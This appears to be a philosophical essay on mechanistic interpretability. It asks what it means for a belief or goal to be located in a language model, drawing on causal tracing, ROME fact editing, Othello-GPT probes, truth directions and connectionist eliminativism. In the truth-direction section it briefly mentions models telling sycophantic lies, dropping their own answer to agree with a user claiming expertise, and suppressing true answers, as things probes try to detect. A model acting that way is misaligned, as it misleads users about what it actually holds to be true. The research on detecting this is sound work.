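# What it means for a belief or goal to be located in a neural network

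## Beliefs, goals and interventions in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by finding the internal parts and processes that produce them. Researchers in this field often make localization claims, which are claims that a given belief or goal is in a named part of a network. In an influential 2022 study of how GPT-family language models complete factual sentences, Meng and colleagues reported that the facts "correspond to localized, directly-editable computations" (quoted in *Memory in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Memory in Large Language Models*, a review, makes a stronger claim, crediting them with proving that GPT models store facts in local modules instead of scattering them across the network. Whether the stronger claim is justified depends on what "located" means, what a belief is, and what an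 experiment on a network can show.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all recent large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

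Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". For each token the network retrieves a vector, which is a list of numbers, from a table of weights. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer roughly as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

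x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier blocks added. A researcher can therefore examine each block's contribution separately, or draw the network as a graph of parts that pass information to one another, as the software toolkit *MURANO* (2026) does.

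An attention block consists of several attention heads, the only parts of the network that move information from one token position to another. A head computes a score for each pair of positions, which determines how much of one position's transformed vector the head adds to the stream at the other. An MLP block works on each position separately. One weight matrix turns the stream's vector into a longer list of activations, and after a non-linear step a second matrix turns that list into a vector to add back to the stream. Zhang and colleagues describe a common picture of the MLP as a memory of keys and values, in which a unit's incoming weights match a pattern, such as the name of a landmark, and its outgoing weights supply the information associated with it.

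A neuron, meaning a single number in an activation vector, usually doesn't stand for one thing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) reviews evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that the things people can interpret often correspond to directions. A direction is a line in the space of possible activations, and a position along it is a weighted sum of neurons, d = αa₁ + βa₂ + … . A subspace extends this to several dimensions.

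A direction can represent something that no single neuron does. For example, suppose a text about Seattle adds 1 to the activation of each of two neurons, and a text in French adds 1 to the first neuron's activation and subtracts 1 from the second's.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About Seattle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| In French | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
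| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If neuron 1 is at 1, the text could be about Seattle or in French. If neuron 2 is at 0, both properties could be present or neither. But the sum of the two neurons is 2 exactly when the text is about Seattle, and their difference is 2 exactly when it is in French. Real networks seem to use superposition, which means they represent many more properties than they have neurons, with directions that are almost at right angles. This causes some interference between the properties.

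Mueller and colleagues point out, however, that the coefficients α and β are not part of the network. A researcher has to find them, usually by training a classifier or another added component, and there are infinitely many candidate directions. Heads and neurons are already parts of the network, so a researcher can go through them all.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers often talk about a network's "features", sometimes meaning things inside the network and sometimes things in its input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for people in the field, gives examples of both. In one well-known paper, features are things that weights connect, so they must be inside the network. In another, a feature is the colour red or a dog's snout, which is in the picture that the network classifies.

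Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend doing the same for neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, such as an activation pattern or a direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as Seattle, or that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Only the vehicle is located in the network. A localization claim pairs a vehicle with a content, and it can be wrong about either. For example, a direction said to represent Seattle might be real and important but represent large American cities in general.

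Representations of facts are harder to locate than representations of objects. Williams and colleagues list it as an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. A direction for Seattle would presumably also be active when the prompt is about Seattle's rain, so finding that direction is not enough to locate the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

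### Belief and goal

A network could represent Seattle without having any belief or desire about it. Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit, which they often illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be word for word the same, but if a list doesn't match the purchases, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, whereas a goal is like the shopper's list because the system acts to bring it about.

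Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor of direction of fit into a test of how mental states behave. He proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that p is false, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to make p true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the test fails for both beliefs and desires. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting it when they start to lose. Requiring that the driver accept the perception as accurate would handle the driver's case, but accepting it is already a belief, so the definition would become circular.

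This looks like a good objection to any attempt to say what belief and desire consist in. It is less damaging to direction of fit as a working distinction, because Sobel and Copp grant that different norms apply to the two states. But someone can have a desire without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of theories of desire, gives the example of a person who craves a mango but does nothing to get one, because there are none in the house and she is unwilling to go out. So a goal is better understood as a disposition to act to bring something about when the occasion arises.

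None of this assumes that language models have beliefs or goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents, programs built around a language model that keep their records in ordinary English, can have both. It names psychofunctionalism as a likely exception, because that view defines belief by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition, and language agents may be too unlike humans internally to qualify. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying belief state could predict a model's different outputs. This description was of doubtful use for early models but predicted the behaviour of highly capable ones well, at least in one-off decision problems. A sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Even so, one can ask where a state would be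 located in a network if it plays the role of a belief, such as the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

### Causes and interventions

Most evidence for localization claims comes from experiments in which a researcher changes something inside a network and observes the effect on the output. These experiments fit James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

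The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples that show "intervention" has to mean something stricter than interference. In the first, falling air pressure moves a barometer's dial and also brings a storm, so the dial predicts the storm, but turning the dial by hand doesn't change the weather. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | dial = low) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(dial = low)) equals it, where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. In the second, a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover faster because of the placebo effect. The doctor changed the amount of drug in their bodies, but the act of giving it affected their recovery by a route other than the drug itself.

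Woodward's conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y exclude both cases:

- I causes X.
- I overrides X's other causes, so that I alone fixes X's value.
- I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. The placebo case breaks this condition.
- I is independent of Y's other causes. Nothing that brings I about may affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and I must leave causes of Y that lie off the path through X at the values they had. An experimenter who looks at the air pressure before deciding where to set the dial breaks this one.

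The size of X's effect on Y is the difference between the values Y takes when interventions set X to two different values. The size may differ with background circumstances.

The definition uses causal words, so it cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. It is still usable, because an experimenter can check its conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. The definition also counts absences as causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of the plant's death, and likewise a neuron that stays at zero can be a cause of a network's output.

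A neural network is in one respect an ideal subject for this account, because researchers can intervene on it more exactly and repeatably than in any drug trial. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations, and Y is the output. A researcher can replace any part of H₂ with any number, rerun the same input, and get the same result every time. The replacement automatically overrides the other causes of that part of H₂.

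The difficulty is that researchers set an activation or a weight, while the localization claim is about a belief. A manipulation that changes the belief may also change other things that affect the output. Philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that overlapping causes are a problem for every use of interventionism on complex systems, including brains, and that experimenters can design controls for them.

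### Five tools

- In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the network's activations. The network itself runs exactly as it would have done without the probe.
- In ablation, a researcher sets chosen activations, for instance the output of one attention head, to zero or to their average value. If the network then does worse at a task, its performance depended on them.
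- In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the example that Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give, activations from "The capital of France is" go into a run on "The capital of Germany is", and the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris".
- In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations in order to change behaviour. One common recipe takes the average activations over prompts that bring out the behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that bring out its opposite.
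- In weight editing, a researcher changes selected weights so that the network gives a new answer about something, usually with a penalty for disturbing its other answers. The change remains in force for every later input.

Ablation, patching and steering intervene on activations for a single run. Weight editing intervenes on the weights, which changes the activations in all later runs. Probing does not intervene, so a successful probe shows only a correlation between activations and the property it predicts. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and, with good enough instruments, reading the word off the ripples. This might be possible even though the pond represents nothing. They add that, on mainstream theories, a representation must carry information about something, affect behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the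 thing it is about. Standard probing gives evidence only for the first of these conditions.

Probes can, however, help researchers choose what to intervene on. Millière and Buckner describe a method in which Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe for a property, deleted the direction it found, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until probes could no longer find the property. If the network's predictions then get worse, that is some reason to think it was using the information.

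Researchers often report patching results as a fraction. Suppose a network's preference for "Paris" over "Berlin" is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Germany prompt, and 2 on the Germany prompt with the patch. The patch has recovered (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75 of the difference. Asiaee stresses that such a score is an average over some population of prompts and interventions, and that changing the population changes the claim.

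### Four meanings of "located"

Suppose that a model reliably completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and that somebody says the fact is located in layer 17. The claim could mean any of these:

- Stored at: weights in layer 17 hold the information, even while the model is processing a cake recipe.
- Carried at: activations in layer 17 transmit the information when the model processes the prompt.
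- Changeable at: a change in layer 17 would alter the belief, and with it the answer.
- Constituted by: parts of layer 17 make up the belief.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer another. If the prompt begins with a story in which the Space Needle stands in Oslo, activations will carry the information that it is in Oslo, but no weights will hold it. Even without the story, a network can store a fact in one place and carry it in another. Zhang and colleagues report evidence from causal tracing, the form of patching that Meng and colleagues used, that MLP blocks retrieve the fact at the tokens of the landmark's name and attention at the last token brings it there. If so, activations late in the network carry a fact that the weights around them do not hold.

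Being able to change a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer stores the fact. A researcher could edit a late layer so that it adds a strong push towards "Paris" whenever the Space Needle has come up. The model would then answer "Paris", even though the weights that held "Seattle" were unchanged. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes the same point about current editing methods: the layer they edit may or may not be where the network stores the fact. Editing a layer that does store a fact can also leave the output unchanged, if another layer holds a copy and either copy is enough for the right answer.

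"Constituted by" is the most demanding of the four. Changing the vector for the token "Needle" would probably spoil the answer about Seattle and many answers about sewing, but few people would call that vector part of the belief.

A higher-level state supervenes on lower-level states when it cannot differ unless they differ. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, since two screens with identical pixels show the same picture. If a model's beliefs supervene on its weights and activations, two copies with the same weights and the same input cannot differ in what they believe. Supervenience tells us very little about where a belief is located, because whatever supervenes on layer 17 also supervenes on the whole network. Two networks that are alike everywhere are alike in layer 17. A belief could therefore supervene on the whole network whether it is located in a single neuron or spread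 over every weight.

Constitution is the non-causal relation between a whole and the parts that make it up. Bricks, for example, make up a wall but don't cause it. Williams and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where a neuron's firing counts as one simple event at one level of description and consists of ion channels opening and closing at the level below. Constitution is hard to reconcile with Woodward's conditions, which require that X can change while the other causes of Y stay fixed. If certain activations make up a belief, nobody can change the belief while holding all of those activations fixed. A researcher who patches them changes the belief in the same act, rather than causing it to change afterwards. The experiment can show that the output depends on those activations, but not whether they make up the belief or are only something the belief needs in order to have its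 effects.

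## The view that each belief is stored in an identifiable part

The main philosophical reason to expect a belief to have a location is the representational theory of mind, which Jerry Fodor defended in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). On this theory, someone believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle when they have an inner physical state, called a vehicle, that has that content and plays the causal role of a belief, combining with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires in producing action. A vehicle with the same content could instead play the role of a desire. Because vehicles are physical states that cause things, each must have a location.

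Even if beliefs have vehicles, they may still be hard to find, because a vehicle could take up a whole network or carry many contents. The view that each belief is stored in an identifiable part adds that different beliefs have different vehicles, and that each vehicle is in a part small enough for researchers to identify and change. Its defenders can make an exception for things nobody has ever thought about, such as that 9,417 is more than 12, because a person can work these out when asked.

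Some critics argue that language models have no such vehicles because training rewards them only for predicting the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system works. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced humans who keep track of the truth on many subjects. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection. On this view, experiments must determine whether a model contains a vehicle for a given fact.

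### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for stored facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors for "Space Needle". The model loses information about what the prompt is about and will probably get the answer wrong.
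3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but reset the residual stream at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the restoration run for every token and layer. The tracing effect of a state is the probability of the true answer that restoring it brings back:

effect = P("Seattle" | noise, state restored) − P("Seattle" | noise)

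Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 with noise, and 0.5 with noise and one state restored. The noise lowers the probability by 0.8, and the restored state has an effect of 0.4.

The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. Noise lowered the probability of the true answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. When the researchers restored the output of separate blocks at the end of the subject's name, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks up to 1.6.

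A further test suggests that restoring a state does more than identify the building in the prompt. Meng and colleagues restored a state but froze the later MLP blocks at that token, so these blocks kept their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention blocks produced no such pattern. So a clean signal that the subject is the Space Needle isn't enough by itself, and the middle MLP blocks have to process it. The researchers therefore credited these blocks with retrieving the fact, and attention with moving it.

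This is good evidence about where GPT-2 XL carries a fact, but weaker evidence that separate facts are stored in separate places, because the result is an average over 1,000 facts. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### Editing a stored fact

If facts are stored separately but not in separate layers, they must be separated within a layer. Geva and colleagues (2021) had described MLP blocks as key-value memories and found keys for patterns such as television series or ranges of time. Meng and colleagues applied this description to a whole weight matrix instead of single neurons. Let W be the second matrix of an MLP block. A key k is the list of activations that the block computes at the last token of a name, and the value v is the vector that the block then adds to the residual stream. W works as a memory if Wk ≈ v for many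 key-value pairs at once.

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, puts a new pair into this memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first find its key, k\*, by averaging the block's activations over texts that end in "Space Needle" after various random openings. Then they search for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally they change the matrix:

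W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the Space Needle's key now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. That number is close to zero for most keys that are unlike k\*, so most other memories should survive.

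Meng and colleagues tested ROME with false statements to which the model had assigned low probability. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in almost all cases, and in 96.4% of cases with rephrased prompts. They also tested similar subjects for which the old answer was true. The correct answer was more probable in 75.4% of these cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary retraining of one layer reduced this figure to 40.4%. After an edit associating the physicist Pierre Curie with medicine, the model generated text saying that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Edits worked best around the layers and token that tracing had identified, though *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later cast doubt on the link between tracing results and editing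 success.

If the memory picture is right, the identifiable part specific to the Space Needle is a key and the value it retrieves. Storing the new association changes the whole matrix, and the same weights help to store many other facts (superposition again). A defender of separate beliefs can accept this, because one can still change the pair without changing much else, but can no longer point to a set of weights that holds only this fact.

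ROME's edits work in only one direction, which makes it even more awkward to call these pairs beliefs. GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. Somebody who believes one normally believes the other. Perhaps GPT stores one belief twice, but it seems more natural to say that ROME changes an association between a name and a property, which is less than a belief.

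### One cause behind many answers

An edit that changes the answers to many different prompts matters because of an older argument about what neural networks can know. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies asked what it would take for a network to know a rule that it doesn't represent explicitly. Behaving in accordance with the rule is not enough. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains why with the example of a network that names the city where a tourist attraction is. The network might have memorised a separate answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, or all these prompts might lead to "Paris" through a single internal state. The answers would be the same, but only a network with the single state would have what Davies called tacit knowledge, because it would contain "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the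 answers that the knowledge explains.

Researchers can tell these networks apart by intervening on them. Changing a common state changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised route changes only one. This gives Budding a reply to W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could know which of several sets of rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says.

Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. He argued that prompts can reach the same internal state only if they share a physical property that sends them there. In a distributed network, the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no such property. Budding replies that the activations don't have to be identical, because language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and similar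 vectors can set off the same process. As evidence that this happens, Budding cites ROME, whose edits carry over to paraphrases and mostly don't affect other subjects.

Budding's reply to Davies is convincing, but the evidence from ROME is less so. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower contains the last token of its name, so a strong enough change at that token could alter all the answers even in a network that had memorised each one separately. The edit shows that the new association is a common cause of many answers, but the original association may not have been. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and says that a common cause might extend over several layers.

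Tacit knowledge might also not count as belief. Gareth Evans and Davies noted that speakers use their tacit knowledge of grammar mainly to form and understand sentences, whereas they can use a belief for all sorts of purposes. Budding leaves this question aside.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best evidence for a locatable representation comes from a model that plays a board game. In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a system's internal state to represent some feature, and illustrates them with a map of Toronto:

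- Information: the state carries information about the feature. In symbols, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) must be above zero, where H measures how unpredictable the state R is, with or without knowledge of the feature z.
- Exploitability: the system can make its behaviour depend on that information in a way that fits its content. A map that is only good for soaking up spilled milk fails this condition.
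- Behaviour: using the information enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up when circumstances change a little, as a map helps its owner get around from any starting point.
- Role: the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, since nobody's route depends on it.

Unlike the mainstream theories that Millière and Buckner describe, Yetman doesn't require that the state be able to misrepresent. One reason is that an error may not affect what a system does. For example, a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will still work for a driver who stays on the highways.

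Othello is a two-player game in which discs change colour during play. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as lists of moves such as "E6", without giving it the board or the rules. Its moves were legal 99.99% of the time. They also trained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible continuations, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a table of memorised sequences would not explain.

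Nanda and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read from the activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". The probe succeeded, so the activations carry information about the board. Yetman argues that if a probe this simple can use the information, the much more complex network can too. Next, to flip one disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a vector to the residual stream at each layer. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yetman takes this to satisfy the conditions on behaviour and role.

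The experiment is persuasive because the model's moves changed to match the edited content. If the researchers had merely damaged the model, it would have played worse, but there would be no reason for its moves to suit a board with that disc flipped. As an extra safeguard, Yetman recommends Harding's control for checking whether an edit disturbs other contents.

The experiment also shows how much a localization claim depends on describing the content correctly. In the original study, linear probes failed to identify squares as "black" or "white", and only more complex probes worked. Linear probes could read the board once the discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Othello-GPT also doesn't always use this representation of the board. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often selects its move before it has computed the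 board.

The model encodes the state of the board along certain directions in its activations throughout the game. These experiments do not find the weights that store the rules of Othello or settle whether the model believes that a certain disc is "mine". Yetman stays neutral on the question of belief.

### From representation to belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. One is accuracy. On questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers decode from the representation should mostly be true, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Another is coherence. If the model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, researchers using the same method should find that it believes both together and doesn't believe that Paris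 is not in France. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result either.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity requires the representation to work the same way across subjects such as geography and arithmetic. They defend this partly on practical grounds, since researchers could then read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers the researchers don't know. The remaining standard, use, is closest to Yetman's conditions on behaviour and role. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

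Coherence is the hardest of these to meet in full. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' representations against a formal theory of probability and found little exact coherence. It recommends using the theory to measure how far a model departs from it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. That seems right, since people often do. But if a representation marked one wording of a sentence as true and another as false, it would be unclear what the model believed.

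Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because models in 2024 did so little that their behaviour was poor evidence of belief. That reason is somewhat weaker now. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested models on screening patients for kidney disease, playing the game Werewolf and forecasting the results of experiments, and found that the probabilities highly capable models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs. Such evidence helps to show what a model believes, but not where the belief is located.

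### Truth directions

A model that reads "The Space Needle is in Oslo" has to represent that sentence without believing it. On the representational theory, something must therefore distinguish the contents a model accepts from those it merely processes. One candidate is a truth direction, along which the activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. Each belief could still be carried by its own internal state, with the same truth direction marking all of them as accepted.

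Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, noticed that these statements contained no negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% for sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" to between 40% and 60% for negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It stayed low even when the training data included other negated sentences. The probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in simple sentences, such as being a commonly accepted association. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that researchers should judge a probe mainly by how well it performs on data unlike its training data.

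Bürger and colleagues (2024) replied that the model does represent truth, but that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes it up with something else. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations vary as

t·G + t·p·P

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. In affirmative sentences p is always 1, so the probe learns the sum G + P. If G and P are at right angles, its score for any sentence is t(|G|² + p|P|²). For negated sentences this becomes t(|G|² − |P|²). When P is larger than G, the score has the wrong sign, and the probe calls true sentences false.

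Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers G accounted for more than P. So the early probes failed on negation at least partly because they read layers where the model had not yet computed whether the sentence was true.

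This supports truth directions for simple facts, but not for everything a model can judge. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, while a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made its truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one. Some of this variation is compatible with Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, because researchers could still read beliefs systematically if they knew in advance which direction to use for each kind of statement. At present they mostly have to train another probe to find out.

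In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction, worked well on the other types. But they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies, so a general direction does exist.

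Finding a direction does not show that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence of use by shifting activations along a truth direction, which made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Other directions have failed similar tests. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction associated with the false answer restored it in 11.

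Ying and colleagues found a similar difference when they steered the smaller Llama-8B on factual questions. Specialised directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. If this holds more widely, the parts of a model that affect what it says about a subject are tied more closely to that subject than to truth in general, as one would expect if beliefs are separate. But a 5% change rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a direction that covers a whole type of truth is much broader than the vehicle of a single belief.

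## The view that beliefs are spread over the whole network

ROME changes one association by altering a matrix that also stores many others. If a network stored everything it knew in this way, it might have no part that counted as a particular belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) went further and argued that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs at all. They took no position on whether it does. Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism about beliefs is the view that they do not exist.

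### Propositional modularity

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory and claim that it is committed to propositional modularity, according to which beliefs have three properties:

- They are functionally discrete, which means that someone can gain or lose one without changing the rest. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
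- They have content, and their effects depend on it. Someone who thinks that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then hears that it has snowed there, will usually expect the train to be late.
- They cause other beliefs and actions, and one can be active while another is idle.

The last property is easiest to see when someone has two good reasons for the same conclusion. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people ordinarily assume that one of these possibilities is correct.

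Most earlier models of memory fit this description. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes that proposition and leaves the others, and a search of memory may activate some nodes but not others.

### Networks A and B

To show that memory could work differently, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, ten of them true and six false. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. The first eight inputs encoded the subject of the proposition and the last eight encoded the predicate, as in these examples:

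| Proposition | Subject | Predicate | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training data.

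Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network stores any one proposition, and the input codes help to show why. No weight affects only "Dogs have fur". The seventh input unit is on only when the subject is dogs, so the four weights leading from it affect all six propositions about dogs. The four weights leading to the output affect all sixteen propositions.

Network B learned the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to single out any of these differences as the new belief. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks that start from different random weights usually end up different in many places even if they learn the same things. A better test would be to add one proposition to a trained network and see which weights had to change, which is roughly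 what ROME does.

Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the two networks have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, even though either could model someone who believes that dogs have fur. More generally, folk psychology treats people who share a belief as a natural group, but they thought the corresponding networks would be a "chaotically disjunctive set".

### From shared storage to no beliefs

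The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If people have beliefs, these are separate, meaningful states, each of which can be active while others are idle.
2. A network that stores information as Network A does has no such states.
3. So if the best psychological model of human memory is a network of this kind, people have no beliefs.

The word "psychological" matters because if the network only implemented some other program, as a computer's circuits implement a word processor, the separate beliefs could be in that program.

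Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that the first premise is slightly too strict. Someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something, so people don't always gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Egan still accepts that folk psychology assumes something like propositional modularity. This seems right, since the question about Clouseau would make just as much sense if asked about two small clusters of beliefs.

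A more serious problem is that beliefs could exist even if folk psychology is wrong about them. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues knew this, but argued that folk psychology differed too much from their networks to be merely corrected. Stich later abandoned that argument in *Do True Believers Exist?*. If "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything folk psychology says about beliefs, then a few mistakes would be enough to show that there are no beliefs, and similar mistakes would rule out most of what science talks about. If the word instead refers to whatever its users have been in contact with all along, however badly they described it, then it is hard to see how anything could show that beliefs don't exist, and phlogiston might turn out to be oxygen. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, so "there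 are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. By 1995 Stich and Ted Warfield were arguing that connectionism might refute folk psychology but didn't support eliminativism.

The second premise still matters because, if it is true of language models, they contain no separate, causally active beliefs, and most localization claims are false. This follows whether one denies that beliefs exist or attributes them to the whole system.

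### Separate beliefs in shared weights

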